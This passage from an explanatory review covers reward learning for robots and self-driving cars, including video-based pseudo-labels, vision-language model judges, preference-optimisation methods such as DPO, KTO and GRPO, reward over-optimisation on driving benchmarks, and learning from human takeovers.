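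Most of the labels came from scripted teachers, which are programs that compare clips using the benchmark's own reward. The main results therefore mostly show that VOTP can recover a reward formula someone had already written. A separate test on seven datasets used human labels, including some from four people without a robotics background. The average score fell only from 78.6 to 75.5, but on one walking dataset it dropped from 108.1 to 90.8.

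The pseudo-labels matched the scripted ones between 67% and 99% of the time. The match was lowest in the sweeping task, but the policy trained on those pseudo-labels still succeeded almost as often as one trained on correct labels (57.6% against 59.0%).

Luu and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to lift a banana and open a drawer. For the banana task, a person labelled 5 pairs of clips, and VOTP used another 2,000 unlabelled pairs. For the drawer task, there were 10 labelled pairs and 3,000 unlabelled ones. They tested each policy 10 times on each task.

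| Task | VOTP | Human labels only | 95% interval for VOTP | 95% interval for human labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 80% | 50% | 44–97% | 19–81% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 50% | 35–93% | 19–81% |

The intervals overlap widely. With the tasks combined, VOTP succeeded in 15 of 20 trials and the other method in 10 of 20. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 19% of the time. The trials are encouraging, but they do not establish that VOTP works better on a real robot arm.

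The experiments include no suturing or traffic, although KAIST's press release uses these as its two examples and lists surgical robots and autonomous vehicles among the applications. KAIST says in the release that VOTP learns from "just a few videos", but that counts only the labelled ones. Training the real arm also required dozens of recordings of a person operating it, about half of them failures. Luu and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, warning that biases in the video model may carry over into the reward and the policy. They advise careful evaluation before anyone uses such policies in safety-critical applications.

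### What video similarity can miss

VOTP still performed well when Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures or background in the unlabelled clips. In surgery and driving, however, the difference between a good action and a bad one may be almost invisible. A thread pulled gently and one pulled hard enough to cut the tissue can look the same until the tissue tears. A needle draws no blood from a hidden artery whether it passes a millimetre or a centimetre away. A car that clears a cyclist by 30 centimetres may look much like one that leaves a metre, especially from a distant camera.

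The transport plan can also give a confident label to a clip unlike any labelled one. Suppose clip 2 looks like the rejected clip B, while clip 1 shows an event unlike either labelled clip and equally distant from both. The optimal plan matches clip 2 with B and, because it must move all the material, matches clip 1 with the preferred clip A. The normalised score is then −1, the strongest possible preference for clip 1, even if clip 1 shows a needle tearing tissue. Luu and colleagues' solver smooths the plan, which weakens this score but does not change its sign, so a threshold may fail to remove the label.

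Studies of robots that handle objects show that cameras can miss contact forces. In one *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) run, the robot completed its task but hit something with a spike of force that lasted no more than one control step. Touch sensors can provide some of the missing information. In *TaRL* (2026), adding a reward learned from touch recordings raised a real robot's success at picking up a cube from 37% to 97%. A surgical robot that measures force could learn a reward from those measurements in the same way, but the labelled examples would have to include both safe and harmful forces.

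### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Engineers can show it frames from two attempts, describe the task and ask which attempt went better. This needs no human labels, but the answers vary in quality. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on 100 image pairs per task, and the most consistent one chose the better image more than 70% of the time in every task, compared with 50% for guessing.

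A vision language model's choice between two images can depend on the order in which they are shown. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), small models compared every pair in both orders and still chose the second image at least 80% of the time in four manipulation tasks. Engineers can ask about each pair in both orders and discard contradictory answers. They can also train a reward model on robot videos. One such model, *Robometer* (2026), was 27 percentage points more accurate at picking the better attempt than a general model that was given only the final frames.

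*Phase-and-First-Arrival VLM Feedback for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning in Surgical Manipulation* (Liuchen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies using feedback from a model that is more detailed than a preference. The five simulated tasks are picking up a block, picking up a needle, moving a peg, inserting a shunt and pulling gauze. A robot rewarded only for finishing learns nothing from an attempt in which it lifts the needle and then drops it. For each recorded attempt, GPT-5.4 therefore received a storyboard of seven images and reported the furthest phase the robot had reached, when the robot first reached it, and a confidence level for the answer.

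A fixed program discarded reports with confidence below 0.7 and turned the rest into rewards. The reward totalled 0.20 for grasping, 0.55 for lifting and 0.90 for success. The program spread each reward over about 10 time steps on either side of the reported moment, so that training favoured the actions that produced the progress. The policy learned from these recordings and from its own practice.

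| Feedback | Average success on the five tasks |
|---|---|
| Reward for finishing only | 12.3% |
| One rating per attempt | 27.9% |
| Pairwise preferences | 35.0% |
| CLIP, a model that scores how well images match a description | 52.1% |
| Phase and time of first arrival | 75.2% |
| Correct phases from the simulator | 88.6% |

In a separate test with the same model and images, replacing a single score with the phase and its timing raised success from 76.8% to 84.2%. The format of the feedback therefore mattered, as well as the quality of the judge. The reports cost only about $7.20 for 960 attempts.

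GPT-5.4 identified the exact phase in only 33% to 58% of attempts, depending on the task, but was within one phase in 73% to 91%. Exact agreement was lowest for the shunt, because the final position is largely hidden from the camera. A surgical robot is likely to have the same problem whenever tissue covers the needle.

The best recordings came from policies trained on a hand-written reward with access to the simulator's internal data. When the recordings came from robots moving at random, average success in a related test fell from 84.8% to 33.7%. The method still needs recordings of attempts that get part of the way. On a real robot with a surgical instrument, the trained policy picked up a block in 18 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 with frame-by-frame scores. No trial involved living tissue. The phases also measure only progress, not whether the robot handled the tissue gently or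 whether a surgeon would approve.

Driving is a harder test of judgment, because the right action often depends on context. In *DriveJudge*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked people whether short clips of human driving were reasonable, choosing clips that a standard rule-based score had penalised. They then measured how often a judge scored a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one, where guessing gives 50%. The result was 48.6% for GPT-5.4, 56.6% for Gemini 3.1 and 57.7% for the rule-based score. At one cutoff, GPT-5.4 classified 76.7% of the clips correctly, the same accuracy as calling every clip reasonable.

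Sun and colleagues did better by training a smaller model to decide which of seven rules applied to a scene, then using ordinary software to measure whether the car had followed them. For example, when a car edges around an obstacle, the model might decide that the lane-keeping rule doesn't apply but the collision rule still does. This judge reached 78.9%. It needed human labels for 10,732 stretches of driving, so it saves work only if engineers can reuse it many times. The clips were unusually difficult, and general models may do better on ordinary traffic.

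Near misses and contact are especially hard to judge from images. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested three models and a human expert on simulated clips of a robot near a person, showing them only three moments from each clip. The best model result was 56% on a score that balances missed events against false alarms, while the expert reached 74%. On average, the models recognised only 21% of the clips in which the robot was touching an object or a wall. With all camera views, the expert raised false alarms on 22% of near misses, and GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so more than three times as often.

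A judge may also react to an alarming object and overlook what is happening. In *WAtcher* (2026), ten models judged pairs of scenes with the same knife cut but a person's hand in a different place. Eight models caught every dangerous scene, but seven of those eight also flagged at least 86% of the safe ones. A reward built on such labels could teach a surgical robot to avoid using its blade. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) found that adding a robot's motion data and laser distance measurements can improve predictions of danger.

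### Checking inferred labels

Pseudo-labels and AI judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. A video model that cannot detect force, for example, will keep mislabelling rough stitches for the same reason. As *ABC-Align* (2026) explains for language models, adding more pseudo-labels does not average out this kind of error, and correcting it requires outside evidence such as human labels.

Engineers should therefore keep some human labels out of training and use them to check the pseudo-labels. Ten are too few, because even if all ten agree with the pseudo-labels, the true accuracy could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that at least 95% of the pseudo-labels are right, engineers would need to check 59 randomly chosen pairs and find no errors. That is almost six times as many labels as VOTP used for training, but still far fewer than thousands.

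A random sample will contain few dangerous clips, so a judge could pass a check on that sample and still get most of the dangerous ones wrong. Surgeons or safety drivers should label a separate set that includes hard pulls on thread, needles close to vessels and cars that barely missed someone. Where the video doesn't show the danger, they will need force readings, scans or measured distances to label the clips correctly.

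## Training a driving policy on preferences

Engineers usually start preference training from a policy that can already drive. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes two stages. The policy first learns to imitate logged human driving. Engineers then generate several candidate trajectories for each scene, have a person or a program judge them, and adjust the policy to make the better ones more probable.

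The second stage can correct dangerous errors that an imitation loss penalises no more than harmless ones. Suppose a recorded driver stops 2 metres behind a queue of cars. A plan that stops 3 metres further forward would hit the queue, while one that stops 3 metres short only leaves a larger gap. The squared distance from the recorded position is 9 in both cases, so an imitation loss penalises both plans equally. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses emergency braking as an example of this problem.

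### Where the candidates come from

Some policies generate candidate trajectories by random sampling. Others choose from a fixed set, which engineers build by clustering recorded human trajectories and keeping one from each cluster. In both cases, training can only favour trajectories that are among the candidates.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on Waymo's dataset of rare scenes. The dataset's rater feedback score runs from 4 to 10 and measures how closely a plan matches trajectories that people have rated. The recorded driving scored 8.13. Four policies trained by imitation scored lower, even when the researchers kept the best of 128 samples per scene, because most samples showed the same manoeuvre.

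Lu and colleagues then built DIAL, a policy whose inputs include one of eight intents, such as turning left, changing lanes or slowing down. The best of 128 samples spread across all eight intents scored 9.14. A car on the road has no human ratings for picking the best sample, so the policy still has to learn which one to choose.

### Direct preference optimisation

Training on a reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained policy, called the *reference policy* π_ref. The goal is to maximise

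average *R*(τ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this is

π(τ) ∝ π_ref(τ) × exp(*R*(τ) / β).

Solving for the reward gives *R*(τ) = β log[π(τ) / π_ref(τ)] plus a constant that is the same for every trajectory in the scene. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where the constant cancels. For a preferred trajectory *w* and a rejected trajectory *l*, the loss is

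*L* = −log σ(β[log(π(*w*) / π_ref(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π_ref(*l*))]),

where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). Engineers can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model.

At the start, the policy equals the reference, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of *w* and halves that of *l*, the bracket becomes log 4, or 1.39. With β at 1, σ rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. With β at 0.1, σ is only 0.53, so a much larger change would still reduce the loss substantially. A small β therefore lets the policy move further from the reference.

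The loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, so training can lower the probability of both trajectories as long as the rejected one's probability falls faster. The lost probability may go to a trajectory that nobody compared, which is one reason to keep some imitation in the training.

Shang and colleagues used DPO to train a policy with a menu of 8,192 trajectories. No person judged the pairs. The researchers used the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving, in which a simulator carries out a four-second plan while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

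no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each component runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply the result by 100. Recorded human drivers score 94.8.

The choice of rejected trajectory mattered. Pairing the best candidate with the worst gives an easy comparison, so Shang and colleagues also tried rejecting low-scoring trajectories that looked similar to good ones.

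| Training | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 87.2 |
| Imitation and rule-based score | 88.8 |
| Both, then DPO with the best and worst candidates | 89.3 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the low-scoring candidate closest to the chosen one | 89.7 |
| Both, then DPO rejecting the low-scoring candidate closest to the human path | 90.0 |

The policy trained only on the rule-based score drove more aggressively than the policy trained on both signals. It made more progress, but its collision component fell from 97.9 to 95.3. In a separate closed-loop test on 220 simulated routes, the full method successfully completed 30.62%, one or two routes more than the best older method, which completed 30.00%.

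An AI model can also judge the pairs. In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro camera images and overhead drawings of 12 candidate trajectories per scene. Gemini chose one, which was paired with each of the others to make 11 pairs. The researchers then tested the trained policies against human ratings.

| Training | Rater feedback score | Average distance from the top-rated path |
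|---|---|---|
| Pretrained policy | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| DPO on Gemini's pairs | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitation of the top-rated path | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation and DPO on human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation and DPO on Gemini's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Gemini's pairs led to a higher rating than human pairs, but this doesn't show that Gemini is the better judge, because it supplied 11 pairs per scene compared with three from people, and the pairs contained different trajectories. Before any training, Gemini's choices scored 7.30, barely more than the 7.23 for the trajectories to which the policy assigned the highest probability.

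### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

DPO needs two trajectories from the same scene, while Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each trajectory. KTO is named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

Let *r* = log[π(τ) / π_ref(τ)], which measures how much training has raised a trajectory's probability, and let *z* be the reference point, an average of *r* over other trajectories. The loss is

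*w*₁ × [1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))] for a good trajectory, and

*w*₂ × [1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))] for a bad one,

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are weights. With both weights and β at 1 and *z* at 0, each loss starts at 0.5. Doubling a trajectory's probability reduces its loss to 0.33 if it is good and increases it to 0.67 if it is bad.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) applied KTO to EMPlan, a camera-only policy. EMPlan chooses from just 256 trajectories, and part of the network shifts each one to fit the scene. The researchers used NAVSIM's 1,192 training scenes and 136 test scenes.

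A formula again supplied the preferences. Chen and colleagues calculated the reward as

*R* = 0.1 log(similarity to the human path) + 0.5 log(no at-fault collision) + 0.5 log(staying on the road) + log[(5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12].

The logarithms prevent good progress from making up for a near-zero collision or road score. The researchers kept the quarter of candidates closest to the human path. They labelled those with rewards above −0.6 good and those below −1.0 bad, and used the rest to calculate the reference point *z*. An average over all candidates would have included many unsafe ones, which could have biased *z*.

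A plan labeled "good" can still be unsafe. A plan that scores zero on time to collision and full marks on everything else has a reward of log(7/12), or about −0.54, before the similarity term. It still counts as good if that term subtracts less than 0.06.

| Version of EMPlan | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Fixed menu | 81.6 |
| With trajectories shifted to fit the scene | 87.8 |
| With a loss that emphasises hard examples | 88.3 |
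| With KTO and training on the separate component scores | 89.0 |
| With KTO and training on the combined reward | 89.6 |

Fine-tuning added 1.3 points, far less than the 6.2 points from shifting the trajectories. Chen and colleagues did not test training on the combined reward without KTO, so it is unclear how much of the 1.3 points came from KTO. Doubling the number of candidate trajectories to 512 before fine-tuning added only 0.1 points.

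EMPlan takes 21.4 milliseconds per plan, compared with 28.3 for WoTE, the highest-scoring older method in the comparison. The comparison leaves out DriveDPO, which scored 90.0 a year earlier with a much larger menu and a laser scanner as well as cameras. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested EMPlan in traffic that reacts to it. The labels and the test use the same five components, so the gain shows that the policy scores better on NAVSIM's formula, which may differ from what people prefer.

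### Group-relative policy optimisation

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) uses a numerical score for each trajectory. The policy generates a group of trajectories for one scene, and the algorithm calculates the *advantage* of each:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose four trajectories score 8, 8, 6 and 4. The mean is 6.5 and the standard deviation is √2.75, or 1.66.

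| Score | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
| 4 | −2.5 | −1.51 |

Training raises the probability of the first two trajectories and lowers that of the others, most strongly the last. To limit the size of each change, the algorithm calculates ρᵢ, the trajectory's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated it. It then maximises

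average of min[ρᵢ*A*ᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A*ᵢ] − β × penalty.

The clip function limits values to between 0.8 and 1.2. For a trajectory that scored 8, raising its probability by more than 20% therefore brings no further gain from that batch. The penalty measures distance from the reference policy, as before.

Advantages measure only how a trajectory compares with the other candidates for the same scene, so they don't show whether it is acceptable. Scores of 4, 4, 2 and 0 give exactly the same advantages as 8, 8, 6 and 4, so the algorithm makes the best plans more likely even if all four are bad. Scores of 8.00, 8.00, 7.98 and 7.96 also give almost the same advantages, even though such small differences may be noise. If all four scores are equal, the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that scene. Yang and colleagues note that this is common in routine driving, where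 most candidates score well.

Lu and colleagues trained DIAL with GRPO, using two trajectories for each of the eight intents so that every group contained different manoeuvres. They trained on 338 scenes and held out 100. The held-out rater feedback score rose from 7.70 to 8.21, while the best version that drew each group from a single intent reached 7.99. These peak scores are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same 100 scenes to choose when to stop training.

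DIAL's reward formula scored each of the policy's new trajectories by its closeness to three that people had already rated for that scene. In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) used human feedback to match different driving styles. Their policy scored 93.95 on NAVSIM, close to the human score of 94.8, but NAVSIM doesn't measure whether people like a car's driving style.

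### What the Waymo challenge can and cannot show

In their paper on the Waymo dataset, Xu and colleagues examine whether it helps to train on human ratings instead of distance from the logged path. They compare three policies that competitors submitted to the dataset's public leaderboard, all of which use versions of the same vision-language model, Qwen2.5.

| Policy | Rater feedback score | Driving data | Reward for reinforcement learning |
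|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 7.986 | Waymo and CoVLA, a Japanese dataset | Rater feedback score |
| HMVLM | 7.736 | Waymo | None |
| AutoVLA | 7.556 | Waymo, nuPlan and nuScenes | Distance from the logged path |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning works best when the reward matches the test metric, and attribute Poutine's larger gain mainly to its reward. The conclusion is plausible, but the ranking is weak evidence for it because the policies also learned from different driving data and different written explanations of the driving.

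Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2025) report in *Poutine* that the imitation-trained version scored 7.91 on the same test, which would have beaten both rivals. Reinforcement learning with GRPO on 479 human-rated scenes added about 0.08. About 0.35 of the 0.43-point gap between Poutine and AutoVLA therefore existed before this step.

The difference in driving data may matter more. Poutine's imitation-trained version scored 8.12 on Waymo's validation scenes with the Japanese recordings and 7.95 without them. The 0.17 gap is about twice the gain from GRPO, although the two figures come from different test sets.

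Lu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison by retraining several policies on Waymo data alone and giving each the human-rating reward. AutoVLA's held-out score rose only from 6.744 to 6.787, while ReCogDrive's rose from 7.399 to 7.714. The same kind of reward can therefore help some policies much more than others. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would have to train copies of one policy on the same scenes, changing only the reward.

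### When training exploits the score

Optimisation can exploit random errors in a score as well as systematic flaws like the one in the feeding robot's reward. Suppose all the candidates in a scene are equally good, but the score has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest-scoring of four candidates is then overrated by about 0.5 points on average, and the highest of 1,000 by about 1.6, so searching more candidates raises the score without improving the driving.

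Systematic omissions are worse, because they don't average out over more scenes. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, tested the original NAVSIM score, which gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. They built 42 pairs of trajectories that were nearly identical on every scored component, but one of each pair travelled an average of 8.8 metres the wrong way. The average difference in score was about 0.002 on the 100-point scale.

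Policies trained on this score can get worse in ways it doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning raised the NAVSIM score of the smaller ReCogDrive policy from 86.3 to 90.5, but its direction score fell from 98.0 to 96.7 and its lane-keeping score from 86.0 to 80.2. Its planned paths also wobbled more than three times as much. Part of the problem didn't affect the score because the simulator's controller smoothed the plan before the benchmark scored the motion.

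Zhu and colleagues then ran policies in closed-loop simulation on 288 difficult scenes, with and without that controller. Without it, the simulated car followed each plan exactly for half a second before receiving a new one.

| Policy | With the controller, before and after reinforcement learning | Without the controller, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
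| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |

Without the controller, reinforcement learning made Qwen-Drive leave the road in 111 scenes, up from 26. In a similar earlier run, 83% of its plans predicted that the car would soon slow down, but the next plan usually set a higher speed instead. Scoring each plan separately can reward a slowdown that never happens, though Zhu and colleagues did not establish what caused the plans to change.

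NoRD shows that such damage isn't inevitable, since its direction score and the smoothness of its plans improved along with its NAVSIM score. It chooses from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories, which may have helped. It also started from a lower score, so it had more room to improve.

Over-optimisation sometimes produces a gap between training and held-out scores. When Lu and colleagues trained on only the intent that a classifier predicted for each scene, the training score kept rising to 8.16 while the held-out score fell from its peak of 7.86. Engineers can't detect an omission in the reward formula this way, because the same formula scores the held-out scenes. They also need to track measures outside the reward, such as direction, lane position and sudden changes between plans.

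Fixing known loopholes in the score before training can help. The standard rater feedback score compares a plan with the rated trajectories only at three and five seconds and uses the best match. Lu and colleagues compared them every second and blended the matches, which raised DIAL's peak held-out score from 7.99 to 8.21. Blending seems to have mattered most, since comparing at more moments without it gave 7.97.

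A reference-policy penalty limits the damage from undiscovered loopholes in the reward. Suppose the reference policy, trained by imitation, gives a wrong-way trajectory a probability of 0.1%, and a flawed reward scores it 1 point above every alternative. The optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(1/β), where β is the penalty strength. The trajectory's probability rises to about 0.7% when β is 0.5 and to 96% when β is 0.1. A strong penalty also holds back real improvements and preserves the reference policy's mistakes, so engineers have to test several strengths.

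The evidence from driving supports some restraint in optimization. Zhu and colleagues examined TOAD, a method that searches for high-scoring trajectories while the car is driving. Late in the search, the version that penalized discomfort and straying from the original plan chose trajectories with better direction scores than the version that took the highest predicted score. Shang and colleagues also added a reference penalty to DPO and kept part of the imitation loss, but did not report results without them.

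Fresh labels cover behaviour that appears as a policy changes. For each round of DPO, Shang and colleagues drew 1,024 new candidate trajectories from the current policy and scored them with the NAVSIM formula. However, the formula does not account for wrong-way driving, even in new trajectories.

Engineers can add what the formula left out. When TOAD's objective included direction, its direction score rose slightly. People can also catch faults that a formula misses, but Poutine and DIAL used ratings collected before reinforcement learning, so no person judged the new trajectories during training. Yang and colleagues recommend that engineers repeatedly find the policy's failures, turn them into new labels or rewards, retrain the policy and test it on the same kinds of hard cases.

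## Learning from drivers' takeovers and corrections

Researchers call the drift that affects policies trained by imitation *compounding error*. Takeovers supply some of the recovery examples that recordings of good driving lack, because they show what a person did in situations the policy's own driving led to.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a policy chooses wrongly with probability ε at each step in situations like those in the recordings. Over a trip of *T* steps, it can average as many as *T*²ε mistakes, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The chance of a first mistake somewhere on the trip is at most *T*ε, and the car may then spend up to *T* steps in unfamiliar situations, where it may err at every step. A car that makes 10 decisions a second takes 600 steps in a minute. With ε at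 0.0001, it would average 0.06 mistakes if no mistake affected later steps, but up to 36 if they compound.

This bound counts choices as right or wrong. Steering and braking are continuous, so a policy almost never matches a human exactly, and the worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that in some systems, the error of any smooth, non-random policy exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. In one simulated example, applying no control ended with smaller errors than every learned policy. Planning several actions at a time reduced the growth, and recordings that cover more varied situations can also help.

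### Letting the supervisor decide

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, is Ross and colleagues' method for collecting the missing examples. An expert drives first, and the algorithm trains a policy on the recordings. The policy then drives while the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reaches. The algorithm adds these labeled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats.

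If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations its own driving leads to, its mistakes add at most *uT*ε to the cost of a trip, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add if the expert drives from then on. If each step costs at most 1 and the expert can correct any mistake within five steps, *u* is 5, and the bound for the car in the example falls from 36 to 0.3. If a mistake can lead straight to a crash, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than before.

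DAgger works poorly with human experts. A driver turning a wheel that doesn't steer the car gets no feedback from it. Some versions switch control between driver and policy at random, which makes the controls feel delayed. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) lets the supervisor decide when to take over and keep control until the car is safe. It adds only these recoveries to the training data. Researchers use corrective demonstrations in surgery for the same reason.

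Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained by imitation alone left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. The first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, so we can conclude almost nothing from the collision counts, and Kelly and colleagues caution that the data are limited.

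Takeovers also helped to identify risky situations. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks, measured how much their actions disagreed, and set a threshold at the average disagreement in the last quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the policy had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations where it was below. But Kelly and colleagues consider the method unsuitable where human supervisors can't recognise danger and react quickly.

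### Extending one takeover into the future

HG-DAgger teaches the policy what the human did but ignores the action the human rejected. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use both. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

1. Once a second, software forecasts where the robot will go if it repeats its current action for 10 steps, and shows the path on a screen.
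2. The supervisor takes over if the path looks unsafe or unwanted.
3. The algorithm records the human action *h* and the action *r* that the robot would have taken.
4. It forecasts the next *L* situations the robot would have reached by repeating *r*.
5. It labels *h* as better than *r* in the current situation and in all *L* forecast ones.

The training loss has a preference part and an imitation part:

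−log σ(β[log π(*h* | *s*′) − log π(*r* | *s*′)]) − log π(*h* | *s*),

where *s* is a situation in which the human acted and *s*′ is any situation with a preference label. The first part resembles direct preference optimisation but needs no reference policy.

If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a car heading for a parked van at 10 metres a second moves 1 metre per step. When the supervisor steers left, the algorithm with *L* = 4 also teaches the car to steer left 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres further on. The car can therefore learn about positions close to the van without anyone driving there.

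Five students with driving licences supervised simulated cars in one experiment. In the others, a trained neural network replaced the human supervisor.

| Task | Supervisor | PPL's success | Best rival | Supervisor's own success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving in heavy traffic | People | 76% | 46% | 95% |
| Driving in heavy traffic | Network | 80% | 56% | 83% |
| Wiping a table | Network | 80% | 58% | 84% |
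| Placing a ring over a peg | Network | 51% | 35% | 60% |

Training with people took 12 minutes and 10,000 steps, of which people controlled about 2,900. A policy that imitated 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a route. In the driving tests where a network supervised instead of a person, the same rule triggered takeovers for every method, so PPL's advantage in those tests can't come from showing the supervisor a forecast. Removing only the preference part of the loss lowered the success rate from 81% to 42%, and removing only the imitation part lowered it to 4%.

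The horizon *L* involves a trade-off. If it is too short, the labels miss many of the dangerous situations that the policy will reach. If it is too long, the human's action may no longer be right. Ten metres further on, for example, the supervisor might brake hard instead of steering. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the human's performance and the policy's is at most on the order of

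√(training error + label error) + coverage error.

A longer horizon reduces the coverage error but increases the label error. In driving, success peaked at *L* = 4, or 0.4 seconds. The ring task used *L* = 6.

PPL assumes that the supervisor always knows the best action and performs it accurately. All the experiments were in simulation, where a mistaken takeover does little harm. The forecasts can be fairly crude, however. Forecasting with a simple model of the car's motion that treated all other traffic as stationary lowered the success rate only from 81% to 78%.

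### Learning from imperfect takeovers

Several other driving methods also collect takeovers in simulators. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based program takes over for two seconds when it predicts a collision. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also uses a program as the expert and adds data from just before each takeover. *CoReVLA* (2025) uses human drivers in an immersive simulator. Takeovers on real roads are a harder test because human drivers, unlike rule-based programs, can be nervous or distracted.

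*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 11,162 takeovers of production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Each recording runs from 30 seconds before the takeover to 30 seconds after it. About 36% of the takeovers concerned navigation, 34% lane changes and 22% obstacles, so many were probably not emergencies.

The policy plans six seconds ahead. Ren and colleagues therefore treat a recorded path as a negative example if a takeover occurs within the next six seconds. Normal automated driving and human driving after a takeover are positive examples. They use these to train a scorer, a network that rates possible paths for each scene. For positive examples, it learns to favour the candidate closest to the recorded path. For negative examples, it also minimises an unpaired preference loss,

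log[1 + exp(recorded path's score − average score of the alternatives)],

where the average gives extra weight to high scores. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the recorded path scores 2 points lower. It teaches the scorer that the recorded path was worse than the alternatives as a group, without labelling any particular unused plan as good.

The alternatives include the policy's own 32 plans, random variations of them, and the human's correction moved 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier. If a driver swerved late around a street cleaner, one alternative swerves two seconds sooner. Some of the shifted corrections left the drivable area, so they were not enough on their own. In the six seconds before a takeover, the highest-scoring alternative replaces the recorded path as the training target if it scores more than 0.1 points higher. This happened for about 34% of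 those targets. The policy then learns to imitate the revised targets.

Ren and colleagues first tested the scorer open-loop on 15,202 recorded frames without takeovers. The preference loss reduced the average distance between the scorer's chosen path and the human's from 1.75 to 1.56 metres. They then tested the driving policies closed-loop in scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings.

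| Training | Success in 587 scenes |
|---|---|
| Deployed policy, no further training | 70.87% |
| Imitation of the recorded paths | 75.30% |
| Direct optimisation of the scorer's rating | 77.34% |
| Imitation of the revised targets | 81.60% |

The revised targets led to 37 more successes than plain imitation. When another car cut in, the new method succeeded in 227 of 245 scenes, the deployed policy in 213, and plain imitation in 208. That plain imitation did worse than the deployed policy fits the concern that copying drivers can teach a car to react late, although a difference of five scenes could be chance. In a separate comparison, a version that treated the recorded path as preferred to the policy's plan reached only 76.31%.

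The method was sensitive to its settings. Using three early versions of each correction instead of five reduced success from 81.48% to 75.93%. Ren and colleagues compared these settings on the same scenes they used for the main result, so that result may be somewhat optimistic. Other road users in these scenes repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did. Ren and colleagues report no on-road test, and the success checks they describe mainly detect collisions, so it is unknown whether drivers would take over less often.

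### Combining a push with a remark

A push on the controls usually has more than one effect. If a passenger steers away from a traffic cone and through a puddle, an algorithm that uses only the push may infer that the passenger prefers to drive through puddles. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines the push with whatever the person says at the time.

The reward is a weighted sum of features such as distance from cones and contact with puddles. A language model reads the remark along with a description of the push. It reports which features the remark concerns, how their weights should change, and how confident it is. The update for each feature is

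new weight = old weight + (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1).

ΔΦ is how much the push changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model suggests. The uncertainty σ² is small when the language model is confident. Λ sets how strongly the update keeps the weight near its old value, and is large for features that the remark isn't about.

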